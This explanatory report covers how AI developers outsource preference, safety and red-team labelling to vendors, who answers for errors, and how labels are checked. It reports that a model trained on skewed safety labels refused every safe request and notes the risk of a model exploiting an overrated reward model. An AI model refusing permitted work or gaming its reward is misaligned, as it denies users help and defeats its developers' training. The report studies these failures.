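# Outsourced human feedback and safety labelling in AI development: how it works and who answers for it

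## The work that is outsourced and the companies that do it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from text that people wrote for other purposes. That text does not teach a model to follow an instruction, refuse a dangerous request, or pick whichever of two answers a user would prefer. To teach these things, the companies that train the models (developers) need people to judge model outputs, and they buy many of those judgements from outside companies (vendors). The vendors find and pay labellers to compare, rate, classify, write or attack model outputs. Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists the work it buys as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" in the system card of Claude Opus 4.8, the technical document that accompanied that model (quoted from the copy on the website ConductAtlas).

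### One task, there and back

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of the process, describing how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers have changed many details since, but the paper is still the easiest place to follow the route a single task takes.

Suppose a customer types a request into OpenAI's test interface for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. (The researchers invented this example to resemble real requests.) A notice in the interface warns that OpenAI may train on what people enter. OpenAI screens the prompt for personal information, has its model write between four and nine versions of the story, and shows them to a labeller. The labeller is one of about 40 contractors OpenAI found through the freelance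 marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. The labeller ranks the stories from best to worst, following OpenAI's written instructions and using a chat room for questions. OpenAI then splits the ranking into pairs, six for four stories or 36 for nine. Each pair is a preference label, a record of which of two answers a person judged better.

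OpenAI used its labellers' work in three stages, which together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. **Example answers.** Labellers wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large model of the time, to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. **The reward model.** From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI trained a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Training fits the numbers so that the probability of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B equals σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73 per cent.
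3. **Optimisation.** No labeller takes part here. The main model answers some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its stage-one version, which discourages it from exploiting answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

The labeller's opinion of the bear story therefore helps shape a scoring rule, which then grades answers that no person reads. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the values this puts into the model are "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves. Those labellers agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so a different labeller might have reversed more than a quarter of the labels. Even so, labellers preferred the answers of a small model trained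 this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

Safety labels, which record whether a text falls under some category of harmful content, enter the same chain. Developers can also use them to train a separate filter. The OpenAI team first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to guess how someone would later use the text. The team instead asked whether the output contained sexual content, contained violence or denigrated a protected group. It also put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the right ranking of the same two answers could differ between the two phases.

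In adversarial testing, or red teaming, labellers write prompts meant to make a model break its rules, and the developer uses the successful attacks to fix the model. Surge AI, a vendor, advertises this service to developers and names Anthropic as a buyer. Human evaluation comes at the end, when people again compare answers to help the developer judge whether the new model is better than the old one. For part of this work, OpenAI hired a second group of people, who had produced no training data but came from the same vendors as the first group. The two groups' preferences matched closely. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals, but weaker evidence about the preferences of people those vendors would not have recruited.

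A newer product is the rubric, a list of criteria that an AI grader or a human uses to score answers. The vendor sells the rubric, and the developer can apply it to any number of answers. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the trade, demand has moved from labels towards complete tasks, simulated environments to perform them in, and automatic checks on the results. People in the business told Huxiu's reporters of quotes of around 10,000 yuan for a record of one complete office task.

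### Three kinds of vendor

Outsourcing firms sell a managed workforce, usually one that works in offices the firm runs. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research group SOMO, puts Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama in this class. The class is loose, since Appen calls many of its workers "contributors" and engages them remotely. Such a firm can depend heavily on one customer, as Appen did on Google, which accounted for roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue until it ended the contract in 2024. Tech Policy Press reported that SOMO's data still list Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as Appen customers.

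Labour platforms hire labellers online as independent contractors and pay them by the task or the hour. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005, advertises more than 500,000 contractors. Scale AI is the best-known platform in AI training; investors valued it at over $29 billion in 2025, when Meta bought 49 per cent of it. To labellers, this can seem unlike working for a company at all. AFP (2025) interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, who worked for five platforms at once and earned between five and 25 US cents a task.

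Brokers of credentialed experts are also legally platforms, and SOMO lists one of them, Mercor, alongside Mechanical Turk's competitors. But they sell the judgement of lawyers, doctors, programmers and people with doctorates. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, applicants typically start with a video interview conducted by an AI avatar, and Mercor says it accepts one or two in a hundred. This part of the market has grown fastest. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 per cent of that came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

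Two smaller rivals also have substantial revenue. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reported that Handshake, which began as a careers network for students, passed $1 billion in gross annualised revenue in 2026, and that micro1 went from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Annualised revenue projects a recent rate over a full year, and the gross figure includes money passed on to contractors. According to the newsletter AI for Social Impact, Handshake could draw on 18 million existing users, over 500,000 of them with PhDs.

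These vendors work for competing developers at the same time, including developers in other countries. Forbes estimates that six large Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

### What outsiders can map

It is hard to establish how many vendors there are and which companies they supply. SOMO's 2026 map, the most direct attempt, shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 vendors between them. Amazon uses 18, and Google and Microsoft use 15 each. Twenty of the 30 vendors have their headquarters in the United States, but their labellers may work elsewhere.

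SOMO compiled the map from press reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Scale AI did not confirm that Amazon was a customer when SOMO asked before publication. Silva therefore calls the map likely incomplete, and the count is best read as "at least 30" vendors. The count also does not show how much work each vendor does. The five companies covered do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the largest buyers of human feedback.

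For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for news of 36 model providers and used a language model to extract every business relationship from over 13,000 documents. Their dataset lists Scale AI as a supplier to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It records each relationship as it stood when the source document appeared, so some may since have ended. Google, for example, announced in 2025 that it would leave Scale AI. The researchers checked 50 entries by hand and confirmed 45 in full; four of the other five had sources they could no longer check. The method is sound enough for relationships that companies announce, but it misses private deals, as the researchers say, and labelling contracts are usually private.

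Estimates of the market's size depend on how it is defined. Slator's *The Data Industry Making LLMs Ready for the Real World* projects that "data for AI" will grow from $9.3 billion to $21.5 billion by 2031, while SOMO cites a forecast that data collection and labelling will reach $10.2 billion only in 2034. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, puts the workforce in the "millions", mostly in poorer countries, and there is no firmer figure.

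### Why developers buy the work

It would be a mistake to treat all this as a device for avoiding responsibility. Developers have ordinary reasons to buy human judgement in.

Developers outsource this work partly for speed. A research team that finds a weakness in its model wants labels within days, before the next training run, and doesn't want to recruit and train people for a job that may last three weeks. Surge AI advertises that it lets Anthropic launch new jobs without first spending months on long guidelines. Developers also need judges in every language their models answer in, which can mean dozens, and Slator's account of the industry describes recruiting and managing these scattered workforces as the hard part of the business. Some jobs also require rare expertise. Few developers could keep a staff of tax lawyers and cardiologists busy all year, but a broker can find each of them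 ten hours of work.

Demand also swings sharply, and outsourcing gives developers flexibility by shifting the risk to vendors. One contractor told Bianet that her project's workforce tripled shortly after she joined, just as the client cut the time it allowed for each task. Vendors are constantly exposed to these swings because a single customer can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue, according to SOMO, while the large buyers each use several vendors.

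Outside judgement has some value of its own, because people who built a model know what it is supposed to do and tend to read its answers generously. OpenAI's held-out labellers provided a modest version of this check. But it is doubtful how far a paid vendor can provide it, because a vendor that wants the next contract has a reason not to displease the buyer.

Companies also outsource to reduce costs. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that AI companies may gain more by sending data work to countries with lower wages and lighter legal duties than by bringing it in-house. This is consistent with the pay that Fuentes described, and cost explains a good deal about simple labelling. It explains rather little about expert work, which is now the fastest-growing part of the market. Mercor, which brokers such work, pays about two thirds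 of its revenue to its contractors, and a developer looking for cheap labour would not start with physicians. Not all low-paid work goes abroad, either. CWA, an American union, stresses that some of the data workers who serve the big technology companies are in the United States.

### Accountability and the problem of many hands

None of these reasons settles who should answer when a label is wrong, or when the work injures the person doing it. People often use "accountability" just to praise organisations that behave well. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Bovens gave it a narrower meaning that can be tested against the facts: an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a professional body or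 a superior. The obligation can come from law, a contract or the actor's own undertaking. Publishing information is not enough under this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. The forum need not punish anyone, but consequences must be possible.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson named the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisited it for machine learning.

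Thompson did not think the problem excuses everyone. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he rejects the defences that people in large organisations use. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" cannot be valid, since each person in turn could say it and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance also fails as a defence where a competent manager should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if no one could have foreseen the particular mistake. This second point applies readily to labelling, because a developer that halves the time for a task can know that some labels will be careless without knowing which ones. Thompson proposes giving named people the job of overseeing the structure itself. They would need enough independence and inside knowledge to do it, and he admits that these two requirements conflict.

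Thompson wrote mainly about people within one organisation. Cobbe and colleagues point out that AI systems are built by chains of separate companies, each of which depends on work it does not control and may know little about firms even one or two steps away. A fault in one company's work passes to everyone further down the chain, who may notice only when something behaves oddly. They argue that typically no single actor controls the whole chain, and that rules defeat their own purpose if they hold the wrong actor to account. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that commercial confidentiality probably keeps knowledge of risks inside each company, and proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

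This account only partly describes human feedback. Cobbe and colleagues were writing mostly about chains in which many businesses build on a few providers' models, and control in those chains is spread across many companies. In the OpenAI example, the buyer chose the prompts, wrote the instructions, screened the labellers and decided what to do with the rankings, so it largely controlled the labels. Knowledge and legal duty are still divided between companies. The vendor may owe the labeller wages, while only the developer sees how the label affected the model.

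For each step of the work, then, there are four things to ask.

- **Who set the standard?** A forum cannot judge conduct without something to judge it against.
- **Who can see whether the work met it?** A forum that cannot see the work has nothing to ask about.
- **Who must answer, and to whom?** This identifies Bovens's actor and forum, and the obligation between them.
- **What follows?** If nothing can follow, the explanation is a courtesy.

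An accountability gap exists when a harm or error occurs and no party has a duty to answer for it that someone else can enforce.

In its system card, Anthropic lists the work it buys and states that it will use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces and that follow the wellness standards in its procurement contracts. Anthropic set those standards, and both it and the platforms can read them. The card does not disclose their terms, however, as ConductAtlas notes, so a labeller who feels cheated may be unable to point to a term the platform has broken. The platform answers to Anthropic under the contract and presumably risks losing its business. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but only between the two companies. The labellers whom the standards are meant to protect are not the forum, the party to which the platform must answer, and the card names no one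 to whom Anthropic must answer if it fails to enforce its own terms.

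## How a developer's policy becomes a labelling instruction

Labellers seldom see the developer's policy. They see a task on a screen, with instructions that several people at two companies may have written, shortened or explained since the developer settled the policy. A label can therefore be wrong because the labeller misjudged, or because the standard changed before it reached the labeller. Self-harm is a good example to trace through these steps, since any developer of a general chatbot needs a rule for it and a bad answer can lead to someone's death.

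### From the policy to the task screen

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), who worked at OpenAI, set out an example policy in unusual detail in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They describe it as a simplified policy written for their experiments. A content policy sorts users' messages into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response. If a user wants a story in which a character dies by suicide, the model should help. If a user expresses a wish to die, or asks for a method, the model should give a "soft refusal", which acknowledges the person's feelings, gently encourages them to seek professional help and provides no method. They assume that the relevant stakeholders have already debated the policy, and leave that debate out. In practice, too, the next writer in the chain tends to receive the rule without the argument behind it, and has to guess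 how it applies to a case nobody discussed.

The developer's researchers then write the guideline, which must be specific enough for different labellers to reach the same verdict. In a simplified version of OpenAI's instructions, labellers scored answers from 1 to 7. When the model should refuse outright, an answer earned a 7 if it gave a short apology and said it could not help. It lost a point for each fault, such as a judgmental tone, and scored 1 if it contained any forbidden content. The guideline thus turns the policy's idea of a decent refusal into a score, and someone has to decide how much each fault lowers it.

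If a vendor supplies the labellers, its staff may turn the guideline into training material and a test. They are interpreting a document they did not write, and their test may not measure the judgement the developer wants. According to Bianet, the AI avatars that interview applicants for expert work record filler words, cadence and pacing. These have little to do with judging a reply to a suicidal user. One contractor who passed such an interview said the training that followed was isolating and offered little human guidance, which suggests she had few people to ask what a rule meant.

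Whoever designs the task screen decides how much the labeller can see. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies this as one of the places where labelling projects went wrong without anyone noticing. One researcher interviewed for the paper had to prepare websites' terms of service for labelling. He could remove the page code and lose the bold type and font sizes that showed readers what mattered, or leave it in and make the text hard to read. Another interviewee's team labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and used long passages as the unit because it expected labellers to agree more often. A sexual remark made three times in an exchange therefore counted only once, although repetition is part of what sways a jury. Chatbot developers face the same choice, because a labeller who sees only the last message of a conversation will not know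 that the user spoke of wanting to die ten messages earlier.

Finally, a reviewer checks a sample of the labels and corrects some of them. The reviewer is also interpreting the guideline, and a correction sent privately to one labeller may never be added to the written guideline. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits to find gaps in the instructions. For example, they had asked labellers to collect "diverse" answers, and had to keep explaining what they meant and adding examples.

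Even a good revision applies only to labels made afterwards. The old labels stay in the training data until someone discards or redoes them, which is slow and expensive. A model that the OpenAI team trained on safety labels from an outdated policy refused too many harmless requests.

### Three roles for a labeller

When a labeller and a researcher disagree about an answer to a suicidal user, whether the researcher should overrule the labeller depends on why the developer asked for the label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons.

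In the first, extension, the labeller tries to judge as the designers would if they had time to read everything. The designers lose nothing by overruling a label they disagree with. In the second, evidence, the labeller knows something the designers don't, either about the facts or about what some community believes, so overruling the label discards information. In the third, authority, the labellers have a right to settle the question, even if the designers think they settled it badly. Coyne doubts that a lone labeller could have such a right. A group might, if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by its decision.

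Self-harm raises questions of each kind, and they call for different arrangements.

| Question about the chatbot | Labeller's role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | Who answers for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should its tone be warm or neutral? | Extension | People who can predict the developer's choices | Compare them with labels by the developer's own staff | The developer |
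| Does giving a hotline number make the user safer? | Evidence | Clinicians, crisis-line staff, people who have been suicidal | Compare experts with one another and with research on outcomes | The experts for their advice; the developer for choosing and using it |
| Should it ever alert someone else against the user's wishes? | Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Check that the selection and the vote were fair | The panel for its decision; the developer for the terms it set |

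The questions in the table are illustrations, but the scheme behind them is Coyne's. Coyne uses it to recommend that developers split labelling into separate questions and build a separate process for each. This costs more and doesn't settle how to weigh conflicting results. Coyne concedes this but notes that a single process also weighs values against one another, though less visibly.

The last column matters most for accountability. Coyne argues that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, while the other two roles spread it to some degree because they give the developer a reason not to interfere. In practice they probably spread it less than the table suggests, because the developer still controls the process, much as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Coyne also warns of something close to "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises the independence of its labellers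 while continuing to overrule them. Outsiders could check for this by asking what the developer did the last time its labellers disagreed with it, but they can rarely get an answer.

Published practice is mixed. Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT project as extension because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened applicants partly by how well they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Anthropic's researchers, also writing in 2022, mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement, which is closer to evidence. Yet in its general instruction, OpenAI told labellers to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless without specifying by whose standard. One labeller might then apply what she thinks is company policy, while another follows his conscience and a third guesses what most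 people would think. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it partly explains why labellers so often disagree.

That explanation is plausible but untested, and it relies on the methods described in research papers, which may differ from the instructions vendors give labellers today. The remedy would at least be easy, because the wording of a question can show whether labellers should extend the company's judgement ("Which best fits company policy?") or provide evidence of what people think ("Would most people find this offensive?"). To extend a company's judgement, labellers also need some idea of whose judgement it is. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a journalist who had done rating work for several outside companies recalled never knowing whose AI product it was for.

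### OpenAI's attempt to replace discretion with rules

Mu and colleagues' paper gives an unusually frank account of what happens when safety instructions are vague. When the team asked labellers to rank answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries. The team blamed underspecified instructions, which leave labellers to rely on their own assumptions.

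A second gap in the instructions did more damage. The labellers collected several answers to each request, but nobody told them how often the set for a safe request should include a needless refusal, marked as bad. Only a third of the sets did. Across the data, refusals marked as good outnumbered refusals marked as bad by three to one, and the reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers, although the safety labels made up only 1 per cent of its training data. The first model trained on the human safety labels refused every safe request in the team's evaluation set. The labellers may have judged every answer correctly, and a reviewer who checked the labels one at a time could have approved them all. The researchers found the fault only after training, and repaired it by inserting refusals from a handwritten list of about 50.

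Their alternative was to break the policy into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total score for an answer *c* to a prompt *p* is then

R_total(*p*, *c*) = R_helpful(*p*, *c*) + *w*₁φ₁(*p*, *c*) + … + *w*_Nφ_N(*p*, *c*)

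R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Each φ is a feature, either one of the grader's probabilities or a combination of them, and each *w* is a weight. The formula for soft refusals used 23 features.

To set the weights, the team had a model write four answers to each prompt, for instance one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content, so that the correct order was known in advance. For every pair in which answer *a* should beat answer *b*, the fitting procedure adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − (R_a − R_b)), where R_a and R_b are the answers' scores. The penalty is zero only when the better answer leads by at least one point, so a lead of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.6. The team used human labels mainly to tune the grader, and the researchers labelled 518 answers themselves for this purpose. The largest grader matched their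 labels about 94 per cent of the time.

For comparison, the team used the repaired data to train another model on safety labels from people who had done similar work for months. Researchers then judged the models' answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Answers free of forbidden content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
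| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules scored by a model | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it drops when either is low. It treats a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, which is itself a policy choice. A model with no safety training had a higher F1 score than the one trained on human safety labels. A developer who feared harmful answers much more than refusals could still reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels, which gave no harmful answers. Its refusal rate is also higher here than it would be in ordinary use, because most of the safe prompts came from a collection designed to provoke needless refusals, with questions such as how to "kill" a computer process.

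The experiment compares one set of written instructions with one set of rules, and better instructions might have narrowed the gap. It also provides little evidence about self-harm, because none of the 353 prompts called for a soft refusal. The rules produced poorly styled soft refusals until the team raised the share of prompts calling for them in training.

Explicit rules only partly solve the hotline problem. The team's rules for soft refusals count resources such as web links against an answer, so the ideal reply gives no hotline number. This avoids giving a user in Kenya an American number. But whether the right local number would be better is, in Coyne's terms, a question for evidence, and the researchers had answered it by extension. The rule's advantage is that it is written down, so a crisis counsellor can read it and object.

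### From refusal rules to rubrics

OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, partly because human feedback can become outdated when a policy changes. With GPT-5, it moved away from sorting requests, which the 2024 rules had depended on. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training a model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. Its example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from a hobbyist or a bomb-maker. Instructions for judging such answers are harder to write than before because they must specify how much detail makes an answer dangerous, not just which requests deserve a refusal.

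Researchers have also applied explicit criteria well beyond safety. *QUBRIC* (2026), which proposes designing questions and rubrics together for tasks without a checkable answer, cites the rule-based rewards paper and newer work on rubrics and checklists. Rubrics also change the vendor's role. A doctor who writes a rubric is writing part of the standard, rather than just applying the developer's standard as she would when ranking two answers. If she words a criterion badly, the grader repeats the error with every answer it scores.

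### Google rewrites the instructions for its raters

GlobalLogic is an outsourcing firm whose contractors rate answers from Google's Gemini models. Until December 2024, the guideline told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, say, coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch, the revised guideline told them not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or if the task contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

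Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

This defence holds if Google keeps the parts separate. A layperson can tell whether an answer about chemotherapy is readable, and the note records that she cannot tell whether it is true. But if the ratings are combined into a single score, a fluent but false answer may do well. Time pressure makes this more likely. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* recounts that one rater told the Guardian she was pushed to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google's earlier demands were not especially strict either. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors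 say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reports that raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, could in some cases rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and sometimes had as little as three minutes.

The second change was to what counts as a safety violation. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic rater quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Has a Secret* (2025), said that the model had previously not been allowed to use racial slurs at all. From February 2025 it could repeat a slur that the user had typed, but not produce one itself, and the same went for harassing, sexist and pornographic text. Such a rule can be reasonable, since it is hard to discuss a text without repeating any of it. OpenAI's example policy also told its model to comply when a user wanted hateful text classified or summarised. Sawyer's account, however, covers harassment and pornography in general and doesn't mention the user's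 purpose. A rater cannot tell from the instruction whether Google had changed or clarified its policy, or whether a condition was lost between the policy and the guideline.

In its general response to the Guardian's reporting, Google again said that raters help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its algorithms or models. But ratings can affect them indirectly, because a company measures a system to decide what to fix and when to release it. Narrowing the definition of a violation can also lower the measured number of violations without any change in the model.

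### Finding the fault in the instruction

A developer that finds a bad label has to work out where it came from before it can fix anything. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelling and, in November and December 2025, interviewed ten people who had labelled data, nine of whom had also managed labelling projects. They identify five sources of bad labels. In the self-harm task, these might look as follows:

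- Error: the guideline tells labellers to mark down American hotline numbers, and a tired labeller forgets.
- Ambiguity: the guideline does not mention hotlines.
- Impossibility: the guideline asks for a local number, but nothing in the conversation reveals where the user lives.
- Subjectivity: two labellers disagree about whether an apology sounds sincere.
- Identity: the developer wants a human reaction, and the labeller has pasted in one from a chatbot.

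All five can produce the same symptom, a label that differs from the one the developer expected. Retraining or removing labellers helps with errors but doesn't fix an ambiguous guideline, which someone has to rewrite, or an impossible item, which needs more context or should be dropped. Managers often get this wrong. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of labellers, when the task was the likelier cause. Those labellers probably lost pay because of flaws in instructions that other people had written.

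The interviews are better evidence about people who write instructions than about people who receive them from a vendor. All ten participants held research roles in North America, though several had worked on projects in industry laboratories, and a group this small cannot show how common each fault is in commercial work. Eight of the ten checked labels by looking through a sample to see whether it seemed right, and did not record these checks. A review of language datasets labelled for negation, which Harvey and colleagues cite, found no written guidelines for a third of them. One interviewee's team had a better practice that others could easily copy, which was to ask people who knew the underlying theory, before labelling began, to rate each category for clarity, concision, practicality and fit with the theory.

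Harvey and colleagues also recommend letting labellers report that an item cannot be labelled, which helps to separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. GlobalLogic's raters kept a similar option in December 2024, as they could still skip a task when much of the information was missing. But they could no longer skip one on the grounds that they weren't qualified to judge it. They had to write a note instead, which works as a warning only if someone at Google reads it before using the score.

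## Checking and paying for labels that have no answer key

Even a complete guideline helps only if labellers follow it, and the developer usually cannot watch them work. It can inspect the labels, but a preference label has no answer key. If a labeller prefers the warmer of two replies to a suicidal user and the reviewer prefers the plainer one, the labeller may have clicked without reading, or may have read both replies carefully and disagreed.

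A developer can learn almost nothing about any one labeller by waiting to see how the trained model turns out. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developer mixes each labeller's work with that of many others, and often with AI-generated data.

### How many checks it takes to tell care from guessing

To show what a check can detect, Liu and colleagues use a simple model of effort. A labeller judges a comparison carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin. If a share *p* of people would choose answer 1 after reading carefully, then

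P(label 1) = η*p* + (1 − η)/2

The second term is there because half of the coin flips also land on answer 1.

Suppose the developer mixes in gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer, and 95 per cent of careful readers would get each one right. Suppose also that a careless answer has a 50 per cent chance of matching the key. A labeller who is careful 90 per cent of the time (η = 0.9) then matches the key 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5 per cent of the time. A labeller who is careful only half the time matches it 72.5 per cent of the time.

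| | Careful (η = 0.9) | Half-careful (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the key where 95% of readers agree | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| Passes with a mark of 16 out of 20 | 96% | 32% |
| Passes with a mark of 80 out of 100 | over 99% | 6% |
| Matches the key where 60% of readers agree | 59% | 55% |

With 20 test questions, about a third of the half-careful labellers pass and one in 25 careful labellers fails. Using 100 questions separates the two groups much better, but the developer must pay for 100 answers it already has.

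The bottom row is more worrying because the careful labeller barely outscores the half-careful one when readers split 60 to 40. A developer that accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction needs about 50 questions to tell the two apart if 95 per cent of readers agree on the answers, but about 1,650 if only 60 per cent agree.

Much safety labelling involves judgments on which people disagree. Nearly everyone agrees that a nerve agent recipe breaks the rules, but people differ over whether an apology sounds judgmental or how much detail about fireworks is too much. Liu and colleagues found that, of four preference datasets, the PKU dataset had the most close calls. Peking University researchers built it to train models to be safe as well as helpful.

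The model simplifies by using the same η for all of a labeller's tasks, though people probably tire more on long ones. It also treats all carelessness as random, but a bored labeller might pick the longer answer every time.

### What each check misses

Developers usually begin with an entry test, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version at the chipmaker Nvidia, where labellers for an earlier dataset had to pass a training course and trial assignments before joining. Such a test shows what someone can do when she is trying to get the job, but not how she works weeks later or whether someone else is using her account. If it measures agreement with the developer's researchers, as OpenAI's partly did, it also screens out people who might have told the researchers something new.

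Gold questions keep testing labellers after they start work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for them. Nearly everyone must agree on the answer, and the question must look like ordinary work, or labellers will be careful only on the gold questions. Meeting both requirements is hard in safety work, because people often disagree about the ordinary tasks. Passing shows that a labeller reads the easy items, but she may still misjudge the hard ones.

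The same team proposes finding gold questions cheaply by keeping the comparisons about which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in over 90 per cent of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. But the answer key then comes from a model, and a labeller who correctly disagrees with it will fail the question, so the team suggests that human experts filter the list. They also recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred gold questions, since labellers can more easily game a small set.

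Developers also give the same task to several labellers and measure how often they agree. In the effort model, two labellers with the same η agree with probability 1/2 + 2η²(*p* − 1/2)². On a question that splits people 60 to 40, two perfectly careful labellers agree only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they answered at random.

An agreement rate alone therefore cannot distinguish carelessness from honest disagreement. If all the comparisons were alike, the 73 per cent agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers could come from labellers who were always careful, on choices where 84 per cent of people prefer the same answer, or from labellers who were careful three times in four, on choices where 95 per cent do. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 that they agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time, which is just as ambiguous.

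Wang and colleagues report high agreement among the labellers of HelpSteer3, an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia published in 2025. It drew on more than 6,400 labellers in 77 countries and regions. Three to five of them judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Their weighted Cohen's κ (kappa) was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. It is a different measure from a simple percentage, so the 0.89 can't be compared directly with the 73 per cent.

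More importantly, they calculated it after cleaning the data. For each comparison they kept the three labels closest to one another, and they dropped the comparison if even those three lay more than two steps apart. If five labellers answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, averages them and records that the second answer is better. It discards the labels of the two people who clearly preferred the first answer, and the remaining labels agree well.

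This may be a sensible way to prepare training data, and Wang and colleagues openly list the filtering among the reasons for their high score. But the score covers only the labels that were kept, so it is a much weaker guide to how often labellers agreed before filtering. It also provides little evidence about safety, because Nvidia filtered out unsafe prompts beforehand and told labellers to skip requests for high-risk advice, such as a user asking what to do when feeling suicidal.

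Having experts review a sample of labels, the usual remedy for doubts about agreement, has the same difficulty because experts have preferences too. If a share *p*ₑ of experts would choose answer 1, a labeller and an expert agree with probability (1 + *c*η)/2, where *c* = 4(*p* − 1/2)(*p*ₑ − 1/2). With both shares at 60 per cent, *c* is only 0.04, so the careful labeller agrees with the expert 51.8 per cent of the time and the half-careful one 51 per cent.

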